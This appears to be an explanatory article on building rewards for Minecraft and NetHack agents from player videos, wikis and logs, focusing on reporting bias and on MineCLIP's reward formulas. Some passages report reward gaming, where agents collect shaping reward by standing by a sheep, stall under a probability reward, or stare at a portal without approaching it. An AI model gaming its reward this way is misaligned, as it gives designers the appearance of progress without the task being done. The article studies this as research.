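# Gameplay videos, fan wikis and walkthroughs as reward sources for game agents

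## Games, rewards and the records players leave

Researchers have trained programs to play video games using rewards based on what human players publish, including narrated videos, fan wikis, walkthroughs and logs of whole games on public servers. These are all gameplay records, a term that covers anything that documents play. Researchers can use them to compute a number that rises when the program plays as it should. Gameplay records are plentiful and cover many tasks for which nobody has written a scoring rule. But players record and write up only some of what they do, and a reward built on their records may inherit this selection. The program would then earn more for things people like to film than for things they do off camera, even where the game calls for both.

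### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a program improves by trial and error. The program, called the agent, receives an observation at each step, for example the image on the screen, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that leads from observations to actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to make the total larger. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the quantity to maximize is

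r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody shows the agent a correct move. Whatever the designer wants has to reach the agent through the rewards, and if they fit some other behavior better than the intended one, training will tend toward that other behavior.

The simplest reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, so an agent that starts out pressing buttons at random may never finish and so have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, which gives credit for partial progress. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared the two in Minecraft in *MINEDOJO*. Agents that received only the final success reward milked a cow or sheared a sheep in 0.0 percent of test episodes. With a hand-written reward for progress, they succeeded in 62.8 percent of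 episodes with cows and 52.3 percent with sheep, though these figures varied a great deal between training runs. The sparse reward did better against spiders than on the other two tasks, with a success rate of 47.8 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for the hand-written reward. This is presumably because a spider comes to the player, and an agent acting at random will sometimes kill it.

A well-known problem with shaping is that an agent can collect the extra reward without finishing the task. If it earns a little for every moment spent close to a sheep, it can stand beside one forever and never shear it. Shaping also takes a lot of labor, since somebody has to decide what counts as progress on each task and define it in terms the simulator can check. A third option is intrinsic reward, which comes from the training method rather than from the game or the task. A common version is a bonus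 for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Chess has a result and most arcade games have a score, either of which can serve as a reward. Open-ended games often have neither. Fan and colleagues defined 1,581 Minecraft tasks whose success the simulator can verify, but wrote progress rewards for only a small subset because writing them takes so much work. They defined another 1,560 tasks with no simple test of success, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside". It is hard to see how code could recognize a haunted house, but people who have watched a lot of Minecraft videos can do so easily, which makes learning the reward from those videos appealing.

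### Minecraft and NetHack

Minecraft puts the player in a procedurally generated three-dimensional world, with terrain to explore, materials to mine, tools to craft and structures to build. The game has no score to maximize and no story to follow, but the player grows hungry over time, and zombies and skeletons come out at night. Tools progress from wood through stone and iron to diamond.

The closest Minecraft comes to an ending is the defeat of the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate region called the End. Fan and colleagues call killing it "beating the game" in the traditional sense, but many players skip it and happily keep playing. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), in which four agents killed the dragon after dying 605 times, lists the usual stages: make tools in the ordinary world, collect blaze rods and ender pearls in a second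 region called the Nether, locate an underground stronghold, enter the End and destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. A canonical route is an order of steps that guides and playthroughs commonly present as the way to finish a game. The rules force part of this route. For instance, players can get blaze rods only in the Nether, but they can get ender pearls in more than one place. Rewarding an agent for following the route would reward the customary parts as well as the necessary ones.

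NetHack is older, from 1987, and appears as text characters in a terminal. The player moves a hero turn by turn through more than fifty levels, most of which the program lays out at random for each new game. To win, the hero has to bring back the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, escape the dungeon, survive five very hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascension. Death is permanent, so a player whose hero drowns on turn 30,000 has to begin again at the top of a different dungeon. The game reports many events in a line of text called the NetHack message, such as a monster landing a hit or a medallion crumbling to dust.

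NetHack keeps a score, but this does not fully solve the trouble with Minecraft. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard research version of the game in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. They recommended the score as a measure of progress but thought that training for it would probably not be enough to win. The score rises with depth reached, monsters killed and gold collected, and expert players can win while keeping it as low as possible.

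Both games are heavily documented. Fan and colleagues gathered more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft, about 33 years of footage with 2.2 billion words of transcript, together with 6,735 wiki pages and over 340,000 Reddit posts. NetHack has an official guidebook, a thorough wiki, collections of spoilers that give away the game's secrets, and a public server with replays of more than five million games. Küttler and colleagues note that NetHack advice is mostly general because the dungeon changes every time, so it explains how a monster or an item behaves but cannot lead the player step by step.

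### Reporting bias

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme named this mismatch reporting bias in their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. The paper concerns programs that collect common knowledge from text and treat frequent statements as likely to be true. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. A program that used these counts to estimate real-world frequency would rank murder as more common than breathing.

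Their explanation is that people leave out what the listener already knows or can work out, and talk about what interests others. The philosopher Paul Grice described the first habit as a rule of cooperative conversation. People are also more likely to mention a thing the more they value it, even if it isn't surprising, and they don't mention oddities that matter to nobody.

The same pattern is easy to imagine in games. Someone who builds the Taj Mahal in Minecraft will want to show it, and Fan and colleagues chose a video of such a build to illustrate their collection. Players post pictures of rare finds, and they repeatedly write up the standard route because newcomers keep asking for it. Eating, waiting for morning and walking back to base with a full pack take up much of play, but there is little to say about them. Failed attempts are probably underreported too. In Gordon and Van Durme's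 counts, "won the race" outnumbers "lost the race" by 66,011 to 10,430, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. A walkthrough based on the run that Faldor and colleagues describe would need to include the steps that worked but hardly any of the 605 deaths.

This is still an argument by analogy, and the analogy fits some gameplay records better than others. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to differ by genre, and gameplay records differ a lot. The Minecraft wiki has a tutorial for the player's first day. NetHack replays include every meal and death, but only for people who chose to play on the server that recorded them. Video is a mixed case because it shows the long walk home even while the narrator talks about something else. Gordon and Van Durme suggested sampling video to recover the mundane actions that text leaves out, but this helps less if the reward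 depends on matching the footage to the narrator's words.

Gordon and Van Durme wrote that a full account of the bias would require real-world frequencies. Nobody has these for breathing or hugging, but a game program can count every meal eaten in the game, so it is at least possible to compare what players do with what they report.

Selection is not always a fault. Gordon and Van Durme point out that the distorted frequencies in text can be more useful than the true ones when the aim is to pick out what matters. A reward for shearing sheep should ignore most of the walking. If the agent must walk to reach the sheep, and the reward for shearing is large enough and comes soon enough, it can learn to walk without a separate reward for walking. Problems arise when the unrecorded behavior is necessary but its benefit comes late, as with eating before a long trip, or when the reward favors something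 that competes with that behavior.

Findings from outside games are mixed on whether a model trained on a skewed record becomes skewed itself. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models judged common but unspoken events better than raw text counts would suggest, yet overestimated very rare ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested larger models on the typical colors of objects and concluded that size can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found less encouraging results for models that learn from captioned images, because captions seldom mention position, number, absence or what happens before and after. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in one collection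 of about two billion contain spatial language that truly describes the picture. Models did badly on all four kinds of information, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind offered a practical remedy. Captions written to instructions that asked for the missing information did help.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because color is an easier case than order in time. Black shoes and a black horse are black in much the same way, so a model can apply what it learned about the word from one to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam", an example from Kamath and colleagues, look nothing alike. Much of competent play depends on the order of events, so it seems closer to the harder case. But all three studies tested what models judge or answer, and none trained an agent on a reward. An agent may ignore a bias in its reward or make it much worse.

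### Four uses of a gameplay record

A gameplay record can enter the making of a game agent in several ways, and the same omission does different damage in each.

The records players leave can be used to score an agent's behavior. Researchers train a reward model, a learned function that gives a number to what the agent sees or does, and use that number as the training signal. MineCLIP, which Fan and colleagues trained on narrated videos, scores how well a short Minecraft clip matches a prompt such as "shear a sheep". Motif, a method for NetHack, uses a language model that has learned from web writing about the game to choose the preferable of two game messages. If nobody has described a behavior, it can get a low or unreliable score.

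Imitation does not need a score. The training algorithm adjusts the policy until it produces the actions that human players took in the same situation. Ordinary videos do not show which keys the player pressed, so the Minecraft project VPT, as Fan and colleagues describe it, first trained a model on labeled play by hired contractors, used it to guess the actions in YouTube videos, and then trained the agent to copy them. How often an action appears in the footage directly affects what the agent learns, so if the footage contains no retreats, the agent has none to copy. Imitation supplies no reward in the strict sense, although a designer can create one by rewarding the agent for staying close to a recorded path.

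A person or a program can also write the reward from facts in a record. A designer who reads in a manual that an item opens a door, for example, can reward the agent for picking it up. Fan and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 produce step-by-step guidance for some of their tasks, and suggested, without trying it, that each step could become a goal the agent is rewarded for reaching. The steps for a gold pickaxe include mining iron and gathering the ingots, then doing the same with gold. They don't include a furnace, although in Minecraft the player must smelt mined ore to get ingots. We can't tell from the list whether the omission came from web text or from GPT-3, but a reward written from it would give the agent nothing for smelting.

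Finally, the agent can read the record while it plays. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra played "open book" when it ascended in NetHack in September 2026. A guide used this way influences the agent's plans but provides no reward, so an omission in it leaves a gap in the agent's knowledge, which the agent may be able to fill from another page or from experience.

Strictly speaking, players' records produce rewards only when they are used for scoring or for writing rewards from facts. Evidence that an agent copied a habit from videos or followed bad advice from a wiki therefore does not establish that a reward model would have rewarded either behavior.

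Someone building or evaluating such a reward first audits the record to find out who made it, for whom, and which necessary parts of play it omits. The builder then constructs the reward, and the choice of method determines which of those omissions can affect the agent. Next, the builder checks what the reward favors by scoring behavior whose quality is already known, including dull but necessary behavior and failures that look good on screen. Corrections come after this check because they depend on which defect it finds. For example, adding footage of players eating won't fix a reward that gives high scores for standing next to sheep.

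## Working out what a gameplay record contains and omits

Auditing a gameplay record means finding out which moments of play could have entered it, and how likely each was to do so. MineDojo, the Minecraft collection by Fan and colleagues, is a good main example because it is very large, MineCLIP was trained on it, and its collection rules are published. Those rules cover only the last stage of selection, since players had already decided what to record, upload and talk about before the researchers downloaded anything.

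A player about to leave for a mine sees that the hunger bar is low and eats some bread. Twenty minutes later, the same player digs up a diamond. A game agent needs to handle both moments, but the diamond is much more likely to end up in a training set.

### A meal on its way to the training set

Most play leaves no video, because someone has to turn on recording software. Recording whole sessions captures routine events, such as getting bread, along with exciting ones, such as finding a diamond. Players who start recording only when something exciting seems close leave out the routine events.

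The player then edits the recording and uploads it. The videos in MineDojo average about 24 minutes, and Fan and colleagues note that some run for many hours. A three-minute compilation of diamond finds would show no eating, but videos as long as these are unlikely to be all highlights, so editing probably leaves in a fair amount of eating and walking.

Fan and colleagues also dropped every video with fewer than 100 views. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports from random samples of YouTube that a video with 150 views already ranks at the 68th percentile. A cut at 100 therefore probably excludes more than half of what people upload, unless Minecraft videos do much better than the rest of the site. Views are counted for the whole video, so the bread gets through if something else in the video attracts people. The cut mostly removes footage that players uploaded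 for a few friends, and those players have little reason to edit out the dull parts.

Players in MineDojo's videos speak about 127 words a minute on average, not far below an ordinary speaking rate, but they don't always describe what they are doing. A player may eat bread while telling an unrelated story, though few dig up a diamond without commenting on it. MineCLIP's training clips came only from stretches in which the speaker named something in the game, so a meal that nobody mentions can be in the collection without teaching the reward model anything about eating.

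The last step is scraping. YouTube's search interface limits the number of results, so Fan and colleagues searched for channels instead of videos, using terms such as "Minecraft", "Minecraft Guide", "Minecraft Walkthrough" and "Minecraft Beginner". They collected every upload from those channels and kept the ones the uploader had categorized as Minecraft. They favored videos with English transcripts and discarded any that were vertical, age-restricted or under a minute long. They also used a program to score titles and descriptions for toxic language and removed videos with high scores.

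Not all of these rules favor spectacular footage. A beginner's guide may well spend time on food, and the rules against very short and very tall videos remove many phone-sized clips, which one would expect to show only highlights. Taking a channel's entire output is also better than searching for single videos. Zheng and colleagues warn that keyword searches oversample popular content. Searching for channels has the same weakness, but once a channel is included, so are its less popular videos, as long as they have at least 100 views.

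The category rule could exclude more gameplay videos than expected. In the random sample described in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), uploaders had filed just under 13 percent of videos under gaming, while people who watched a subset judged nearly 30 percent to be about games. If Minecraft players mislabel their videos as often, the rule drops many home recordings. Professional channels are more likely to label their videos correctly because they depend on being found.

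The effect of language is harder to judge. The Initiative estimates that about 32 percent of YouTube videos with a detectable language are in English. In *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman compared random samples in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian and found that the mix of content differs. Hindi videos are much newer and much shorter, so a one-minute minimum would exclude a larger share of them. Fan and colleagues accepted transcripts that YouTube had translated automatically, though, so a video in Spanish could still qualify. Their published procedure lists the rules but not how many videos each one removed, so we can't tell from it which rule shaped the collection most.

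### How small differences add up

In an invented example, a stretch of play contains 900 moments of upkeep, such as eating and sorting supplies, along with 90 fights and 10 diamond finds. Published clips show 1 percent of the upkeep, 10 percent of the fights and 80 percent of the diamond finds.

| Moment | Number in play | Share of play | Chance of publication | Clips | Share of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
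| Upkeep | 900 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 34.6% |
| Fights | 90 | 9% | 10% | 9 | 34.6% |
| Diamond finds | 10 | 1% | 80% | 8 | 30.8% |

Diamond finds make up 1 percent of play but 31 percent of the record. Someone who had seen only the clips would think that players find diamonds about as often as they eat.

In general, if a kind of moment i happens nᵢ times and has a chance pᵢ of publication, its share of the record is

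nᵢpᵢ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …)

Halving every event's chance of publication would leave the shares of the record unchanged, so the shares depend only on the ratios between those chances. Here a diamond find is 80 times as likely to be published as a moment of upkeep. We can get the same factor from the shares alone. The share of diamond finds in the record is about 31 times their share of play, and the share of upkeep is about 0.38 times its share of play. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 80. An auditor who knows how often each kind of event happens in play can therefore work out from the record how strongly players select what to publish, without watching them choose.

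A factor of 80 can come from much smaller differences, because the chance of publication is the product of the chances at every step. If a diamond find is 2.4 times as likely as a meal to pass each of five steps, it is about 80 times as likely to be published.

An auditor should distinguish a behavior's share of the record from its number of examples. Upkeep makes up only 35 percent of the invented record, compared with 90 percent of play, but a collection a thousand times larger would hold 9,000 clips of it. That could be plenty for a model that only has to recognize eating. The low share would still be a problem for an agent that copies whatever players do most. Giving the upkeep clips more weight in training can restore the share, but only if the record contains some.

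### What players upload and viewers watch

It is hard to say how closely these invented rates match real publishing. Fan and colleagues write that players "showcase the impressive feats they are able to achieve", and illustrate their collection with the Taj Mahal, an archery range, Hogwarts castle and a base in the Nether. The researchers picked these four examples themselves, so the examples show that some videos contain feats but tell us little about the typical video.

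Random samples suggest that typical gameplay videos are more ordinary. For *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried random video addresses until they had found enough real videos, then coded part of the sample by hand. Games were the largest topic. According to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, some of these videos were game clips without any apparent narration, some were playthroughs with the player's commentary, and a few showed people talking about games without playing. Many were just friends playing a multiplayer game with their microphones on. When friends record a whole evening this way, the video will include a lot of routine play.

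These are the videos that MineDojo is most likely to miss. Only 13 percent of the random sample had more than 1,000 views, and the sixteen most popular videos collected over half of all the views. MineDojo's channel search and minimum audience requirement favor widely watched videos, which are a small part of what people upload.

The evidence on what viewers choose is weaker. Think with Google, a marketing site for advertisers, likens popular gaming content to competitive sports, how-to videos and unboxing. Game Informer (2015) reported YouTube's list of the year's top ten gaming videos, ranked by a combination of views, shares, likes and other measures. Six of the ten were trailers or commercials, and a Super Bowl advertisement for a mobile game came first, so the list reflects advertising budgets at least as much as play.

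The claim that players mostly publish spectacular feats has little evidence behind it at the level that matters for a reward, which is what happens minute by minute in a Minecraft video. The random samples cover all games and classify whole videos by topic, and the popularity lists describe audiences. Fan and colleagues released the identifiers of all their videos, so someone could easily draw a few thousand random minutes and count how many show a fight, a meal, a finished building or a walk. Without that count, the claim is a fair guess about famous videos but doubtful for the whole collection. The narrower claim that players talk about feats more than about upkeep is more plausible, since it relies only on the habits of speech that Gordon and Van Durme documented in text. It also matters more for a reward that learns from narration.

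### Wikis and forums

Selection works differently in a wiki. Fan and colleagues write that the Minecraft wiki covers almost every aspect of how the game works, though this is a description, not a measurement. The pages they collected include tables of villager trades, a gallery of monsters, explanations of terrain and crafting recipes. Wikis of this kind give each thing its own entry, so bread can have a page just as diamonds can, even though players eat bread far more often than they find diamonds. This removes much of the reporting bias, at least for things that have names.

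A wiki may have no page on when to give up on a cave, how much food to take or whether to run from a fight, because decisions like these often don't have names, even though they are part of competent play. An auditor could find missing items and creatures in minutes by using a script to compare the wiki's page titles with the game's own list. Finding missing advice takes more work, because someone would have to go through recorded play, stop at each decision, and look for a page that could have taught a newcomer what to do.

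Fan and colleagues included posts from Reddit's Minecraft forum only if they had at least 5 upvotes, along with the 6.6 million comments on those posts. A beginner's question that got fewer upvotes is therefore missing, as are all its answers, however useful they were. Players use the forum to ask how to do things as well as to show off buildings, so it probably still contains more about failure and confusion than the videos do.

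MineCLIP was not trained on the wiki or the forum, so gaps in those sources cannot explain how the reward model behaves. The gaps would still matter to anyone who used the sources to write rewards by hand.

### Goals that come from the same videos

Selection also affects which tasks researchers give agents. MineDojo includes 1,560 creative tasks, which have no simple test of success. Fan and colleagues took 1,042 of them, about two thirds, from YouTube tutorials, wrote 216 themselves, and had GPT-3 generate the other 302.

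The video tasks came from playlists found by searching for "Minecraft Tutorial" and "Minecraft Guide" and filtered with the same quality rules as before. An annotator first saw only the title of each video and accepted or rejected it as a possible task, usually within a few seconds. For accepted titles, an annotator looked at the full video and its description, then rejected the video, used its title as the goal or wrote a better one. The resulting goals included "make an automated mining machine" and "grow cactus up to the sky".

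People write video titles to attract viewers, and hardly anyone would choose "eating before a long walk". Because the annotator saw only titles at this point, an activity could become a goal only if someone had thought it worth putting in a title. GPT-3 could in principle suggest a wider range of goals, but Fan and colleagues prompted it with examples from the handwritten and video-based tasks, so its 302 additions probably resemble them.

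The tasks that the simulator can check depend much less on what players publish. Fan and colleagues generated most of them by combining target items or enemies with starting equipment and types of terrain, so milk and carrots are covered as systematically as diamonds. But even here, the survival category, where the goal is simply to stay alive, has only two tasks. The agent starts one with nothing and the other with weapons and food.

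An omission is easy to overlook when the reward comes from narrated videos and the test goals come from the titles of similar videos, because the test may not require the behavior that players leave out. Long tasks are a better check, since an agent that never eats can still dig a hole or lay a carpet but will have trouble surviving for many days.

Fan and colleagues published their collection with a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about what a dataset contains and how its makers gathered it. They answered "No" when asked whether anything about the data's composition, or the way they collected and cleaned it, might affect future uses. When asked whether the dataset contains all possible instances or is a sample from a larger set, they answered that all instances are available for download. This is true of the files but doesn't address the YouTube videos outside the collection.

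The datasheet's "No" is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' own list of rules. A minimum audience, a preference for English transcripts and a search for guides would all matter to someone who wants to know how ordinary players behave. Fan and colleagues did document these rules openly, and elsewhere, when discussing offensive content, they warn that their filters may have missed undesirable biases. A skewed collection also doesn't necessarily produce a bad reward. Testing the reward would help show whether this one did, but the datasheet gives later users no reason to run such tests.

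### Server logs and commissioned recordings

Some gameplay records depend much less on players choosing which games to show. The public NetHack server tries to record every game. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro et al., 2022) turned these recordings into a dataset of 1.5 million games played by 48,454 players between 2009 and 2020.

The median score is 836, and NetHack classes anyone who scores below 2,000 as a beginner, so the typical game is a failure. A small number of very successful games raise the mean to 127,218. Players won 1.46 percent of the games, or about 22,000. A collection of victory stories from the same server could be huge and completely accurate and still leave out more than 98 percent of the games.

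The server also stores facts about each finished NetHack game, including the cause of death, the deepest level reached and whether the hero ever ate. The hero ate nothing in 21 percent of the games, presumably in most cases because the game ended too soon. The other 79 percent include at least one meal, and an auditor could compare that figure with how often players' own accounts of their games mention food.

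Even these logs were filtered. The dataset leaves out games that players started and never finished. Hambro and colleagues also removed games that ended by quitting or escaping within ten turns, since some players restart repeatedly until they get good starting equipment. They removed one game that lasted so long that the turn counter overflowed and became negative. They note that surviving that long is impressive but probably doesn't show a drive to win, and that a single game of that length could bias the whole dataset. These exclusions are sensible if the aim is to learn how to win, but they would remove some of the best evidence for somebody studying patience or quitting.

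How a researcher samples the logs also affects the kind of play in the training data. The median game contains 1,724 recorded screen states, while the average is about 6,500, so long games supply most of the material. Hambro and colleagues point out that the bulk of it comes from games with medium to high scores. Drawing random moments therefore produces mostly competent play, whereas drawing random games produces mostly beginners dying early.

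The closest thing to a Minecraft record that isn't shaped by what players choose to publish is a set of recordings that researchers paid for. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains 13,928 videos, totalling 361 hours. Each shows a person doing one of four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, put two animals in a pen next to a village house, or build a house in the style of the village. Twenty contractors, paid 20 dollars an hour, made most of the recordings, and members of the research team made the rest. The players didn't need to attract viewers, and the researchers released all the recordings as collected.

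As a result, the recordings include things a video maker would probably cut. In one, the player falls into a ravine and dies within five seconds. In another, the player finishes a waterfall and stares at it for three minutes until time runs out. One contractor who was supposed to look for a cave seems to have just played Minecraft and made stone tools. Milani and colleagues found these recordings by sorting for extreme values, and estimate that such oddities make up less than 1 percent of the data.

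When players are paid to make recordings, the person who writes the assignment decides what they record. The time limits run from 3 to 12 minutes, and the average cave search takes one minute, so hunger has little time to become a problem. Players start the building tasks with the materials in their inventory, so the recordings omit the gathering that would normally come first. 95 percent of the recordings count as successful, which only means that the player ended the recording instead of dying or running out of time. One cave search counts as complete after less than two seconds, probably because the player pressed a key by mistake. The example training code that comes with the dataset deletes every step in which the player does nothing, so an agent trained with it can't learn from the waiting in the recordings.

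In answer to the same datasheet question, Milani and colleagues said they didn't believe the data's composition would affect future uses, because it came from paid contractors and high-quality paid crowdworkers. That is a good reason to expect careful work, and the recordings do avoid the streamer overlays, altered graphics and modified versions of the game that they found in MineDojo and that earlier researchers had to filter out before training. But if the assignment is narrow, even careful workers will record only a small range of play.

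An auditor who wants to know how often things really happen in Minecraft needs records of ordinary play by people with nothing to gain from making it interesting. Logs from game platforms are less suited to showing what players do inside one game, but they can help show who plays. Ballou, in *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play*, analyzed 1.5 million hours of logs from Steam, Xbox and Nintendo for 3,768 adults in the United States and Britain. Data like these could show whether the people who upload videos resemble the people who play.

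The contractors who recorded BEDD's four tasks may also have made recordings closer to what is needed. They had already worked on other Minecraft datasets, and the original job advertisement asked people to play in survival mode for hourly pay and describe some of what they were doing. A researcher could count how often players eat and mention eating per hour in such recordings, then do the same for a random sample of hours from MineDojo. The comparison would replace the invented 1 percent for upkeep with a measured figure, although contractors who know they are being recorded may not play quite as they would at home.

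## Building a reward from narrated Minecraft video

MineCLIP scores how well a Minecraft clip matches a sentence. It learned from players' commentary rather than hand-labeled clips, so the reward depends on what players happened to say and what was on the screen while they said it.

### From speech to training pairs

Fan and colleagues began with a list of words for the creatures, blocks and items in the game. They searched the video transcripts for these words and took 640,000 stretches of speech that contained one. They extended each stretch to a random length between 16 and 77 tokens, the word fragments that a language model divides text into. They then picked a random instant within each stretch and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around it. Each clip and its words form one training pair.

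A player who eats without speaking therefore produces no pair. Neither does one who says "I'm starving, give me a second" while eating, because the sentence doesn't name anything on the list. "Let me eat this bread" can produce one. The list contains things, not actions, so "run", "wait" and "go back" can't trigger a match, though they are included in a pair if the player says them close to a listed word.

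The clip may not show what the words describe. A player who says "we need bread" while digging creates a pair that links bread to a tunnel. These narrators typically take roughly half a minute to say 77 tokens, so the words can also run well past the end of the clip. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) called the match between speech and picture in the collection "totally a catastrophe" and assembled a cleaner set of 640,000 pairs.

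The 640,000 clips, at 16 seconds each, total about 2,800 hours, or 1 percent of the 33 years of footage. According to Jiang and colleagues, the pairs were a random sample and Fan's group never released them, so an auditor can't count how many of MineCLIP's own clips show a meal. The nearest substitute is a version of the cleaner set, on which Jiang's group trained a model that performed about as well as MineCLIP.

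### The contrastive loss

MineCLIP has two encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of numbers. One encodes the sentence and the other encodes 16 frames spread evenly over the clip. The match score f(v, t) for a clip v and a text t measures how similar the two lists are. Fan and colleagues started from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, and trained only the last two layers of its image and text encoders and the new parts that combine the frames. They made one version that averages the frames, ignoring their order, and another that uses attention, which can take order into account.

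The training objective is a formula called InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. For a batch of B matching pairs (v₁, t₁), (v₂, t₂) and so on, the loss for clip i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp f(vᵢ, tᵢ) / (exp f(vᵢ, t₁) + exp f(vᵢ, t₂) + … + exp f(vᵢ, t_B)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text among all the texts in the batch. If there are four texts and the model scores them equally, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the model gives the right text a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Training adjusts the encoders to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of true pairs relative to mismatched ones. CLIP also computes the loss in the other direction, matching each text to its clip, and averages the two.

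Nothing in this procedure tells the model whether a player did something well. It learns only which words tend to go with which pictures.

### Two ways to turn the score into a reward

During play, MineCLIP compares the agent's latest 16 frames with the prompt that states the goal and several rival prompts. For "shear a sheep", the rivals include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". As in the loss, the usual way to get a probability is to take exp f for each prompt and divide the goal's value by the total. The result, P, is the model's probability that the goal prompt, rather than a rival, fits the clip.

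Fan and colleagues tried two rewards based on P. They called the first one DIRECT:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Here N is the number of prompts, so 1/N is the probability that a random guess would give each one. With four prompts, P = 0.55 earns the agent 0.30 for that step, and P = 0.20 earns nothing. The reward stops at zero because probabilities below chance are too uncertain to be useful.

This small adjustment greatly increased success rates. When the reward was simply P, agents hunted a cow successfully in 0.0 percent of test episodes and milked one in 8.6 percent. With DIRECT, they succeeded in 83.5 and 64.5 percent. This may be because the plain probability rewards stalling. The agent still receives about 0.25 per step when its view matches nothing in particular, and a successful hunt ends the episode and, with it, this reward. Under DIRECT, the agent receives nothing for such a view, so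 it gives up less by finishing.

DIRECT still rewards an agent for looking at its target. The agents' discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward of 0.30 at every step forever would have a discounted total of 0.30 / (1 − 0.99) = 30. If finishing the task ends these rewards, the bonus for finishing has to be larger than the discounted total of the rewards the agent gives up. Animals move about, which probably makes it hard for an agent to collect the reward just by standing still. But with static targets, such as a Nether portal, the group found that an agent could learn to stare at the target without approaching it.

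For these targets they used DELTA, which pays for the change in P:

rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

If we add up the rewards over n steps without discounting, all the values in between cancel:

(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁) = Pₙ − P₀

An agent that raises P from 0.25 to 0.55 earns 0.30 in total, no matter how long it then looks at the portal. Looking away and back earns nothing extra, because the loss from looking away cancels the gain from looking back.

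With discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. The total becomes

−P₀ + (1 − γ)(P₁ + γP₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Pₙ₋₁) + γⁿ⁻¹Pₙ

With γ = 0.99, every step of staring still adds 1 percent of P, so the agent gains a little by getting a good view early. If P jumps from 0.25 to 0.55 at the first step and stays there forever, DELTA gives a total reward of 0.30, compared with 30 for DIRECT.

DELTA did badly on the animal tasks, with 7.6 percent success at milking and none at hunting cows. Fan and colleagues therefore used DIRECT for animals and monsters and kept DELTA for the tasks without a programmed test of success. *FOUNDER* (2025) used the DIRECT formula for a comparison method, while *VLM-AR3L* (2026) used a raw score as the reward and gave no reward until 16 frames had accumulated. A result for "the MineCLIP reward" therefore applies to one formula and may not hold for another.

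The 16-frame window limits all of these rewards. In training, the frames cover 8 to 16 seconds of video. During play, they are the agent's most recent consecutive frames, which cover less than one second if the agent acts at every one of Minecraft's 20 updates per second. Neither window is long enough to include both a meal and the long trip it makes possible.

### The twelve-task experiment

Fan and colleagues tested the reward on four tasks with farm animals, four fights with monsters, and four of the creative tasks. They trained one agent for each group of four, repeated the training three times, and tested each agent in 200 episodes per task. Agents could move, look around, attack and use the item in their hand, but could not craft or manage their supplies. They started with the items they needed: an empty bucket for milking, a diamond sword for hunting, and a sword, a shield and full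 diamond armor for fighting monsters.

The researchers mainly compared MineCLIP with a reward they wrote by hand for each animal and monster task. In milking tasks, the agent received a reward each time it got closer to a cow than it had been before, and 200 for getting the milk. In hunting tasks, it also received 5 for each hit. This handwritten reward used exact information from the simulator, which MineCLIP doesn't receive. Some other agents received only a signal for success, and others received a reward from the original CLIP, which had no Minecraft training. The table shows success rates in percent, with the spread between training runs.

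| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Fight spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
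| Fight zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
| Fight zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fight enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | none | none |
| Find ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | none | none |
| Dig hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | none | none |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | none | none |

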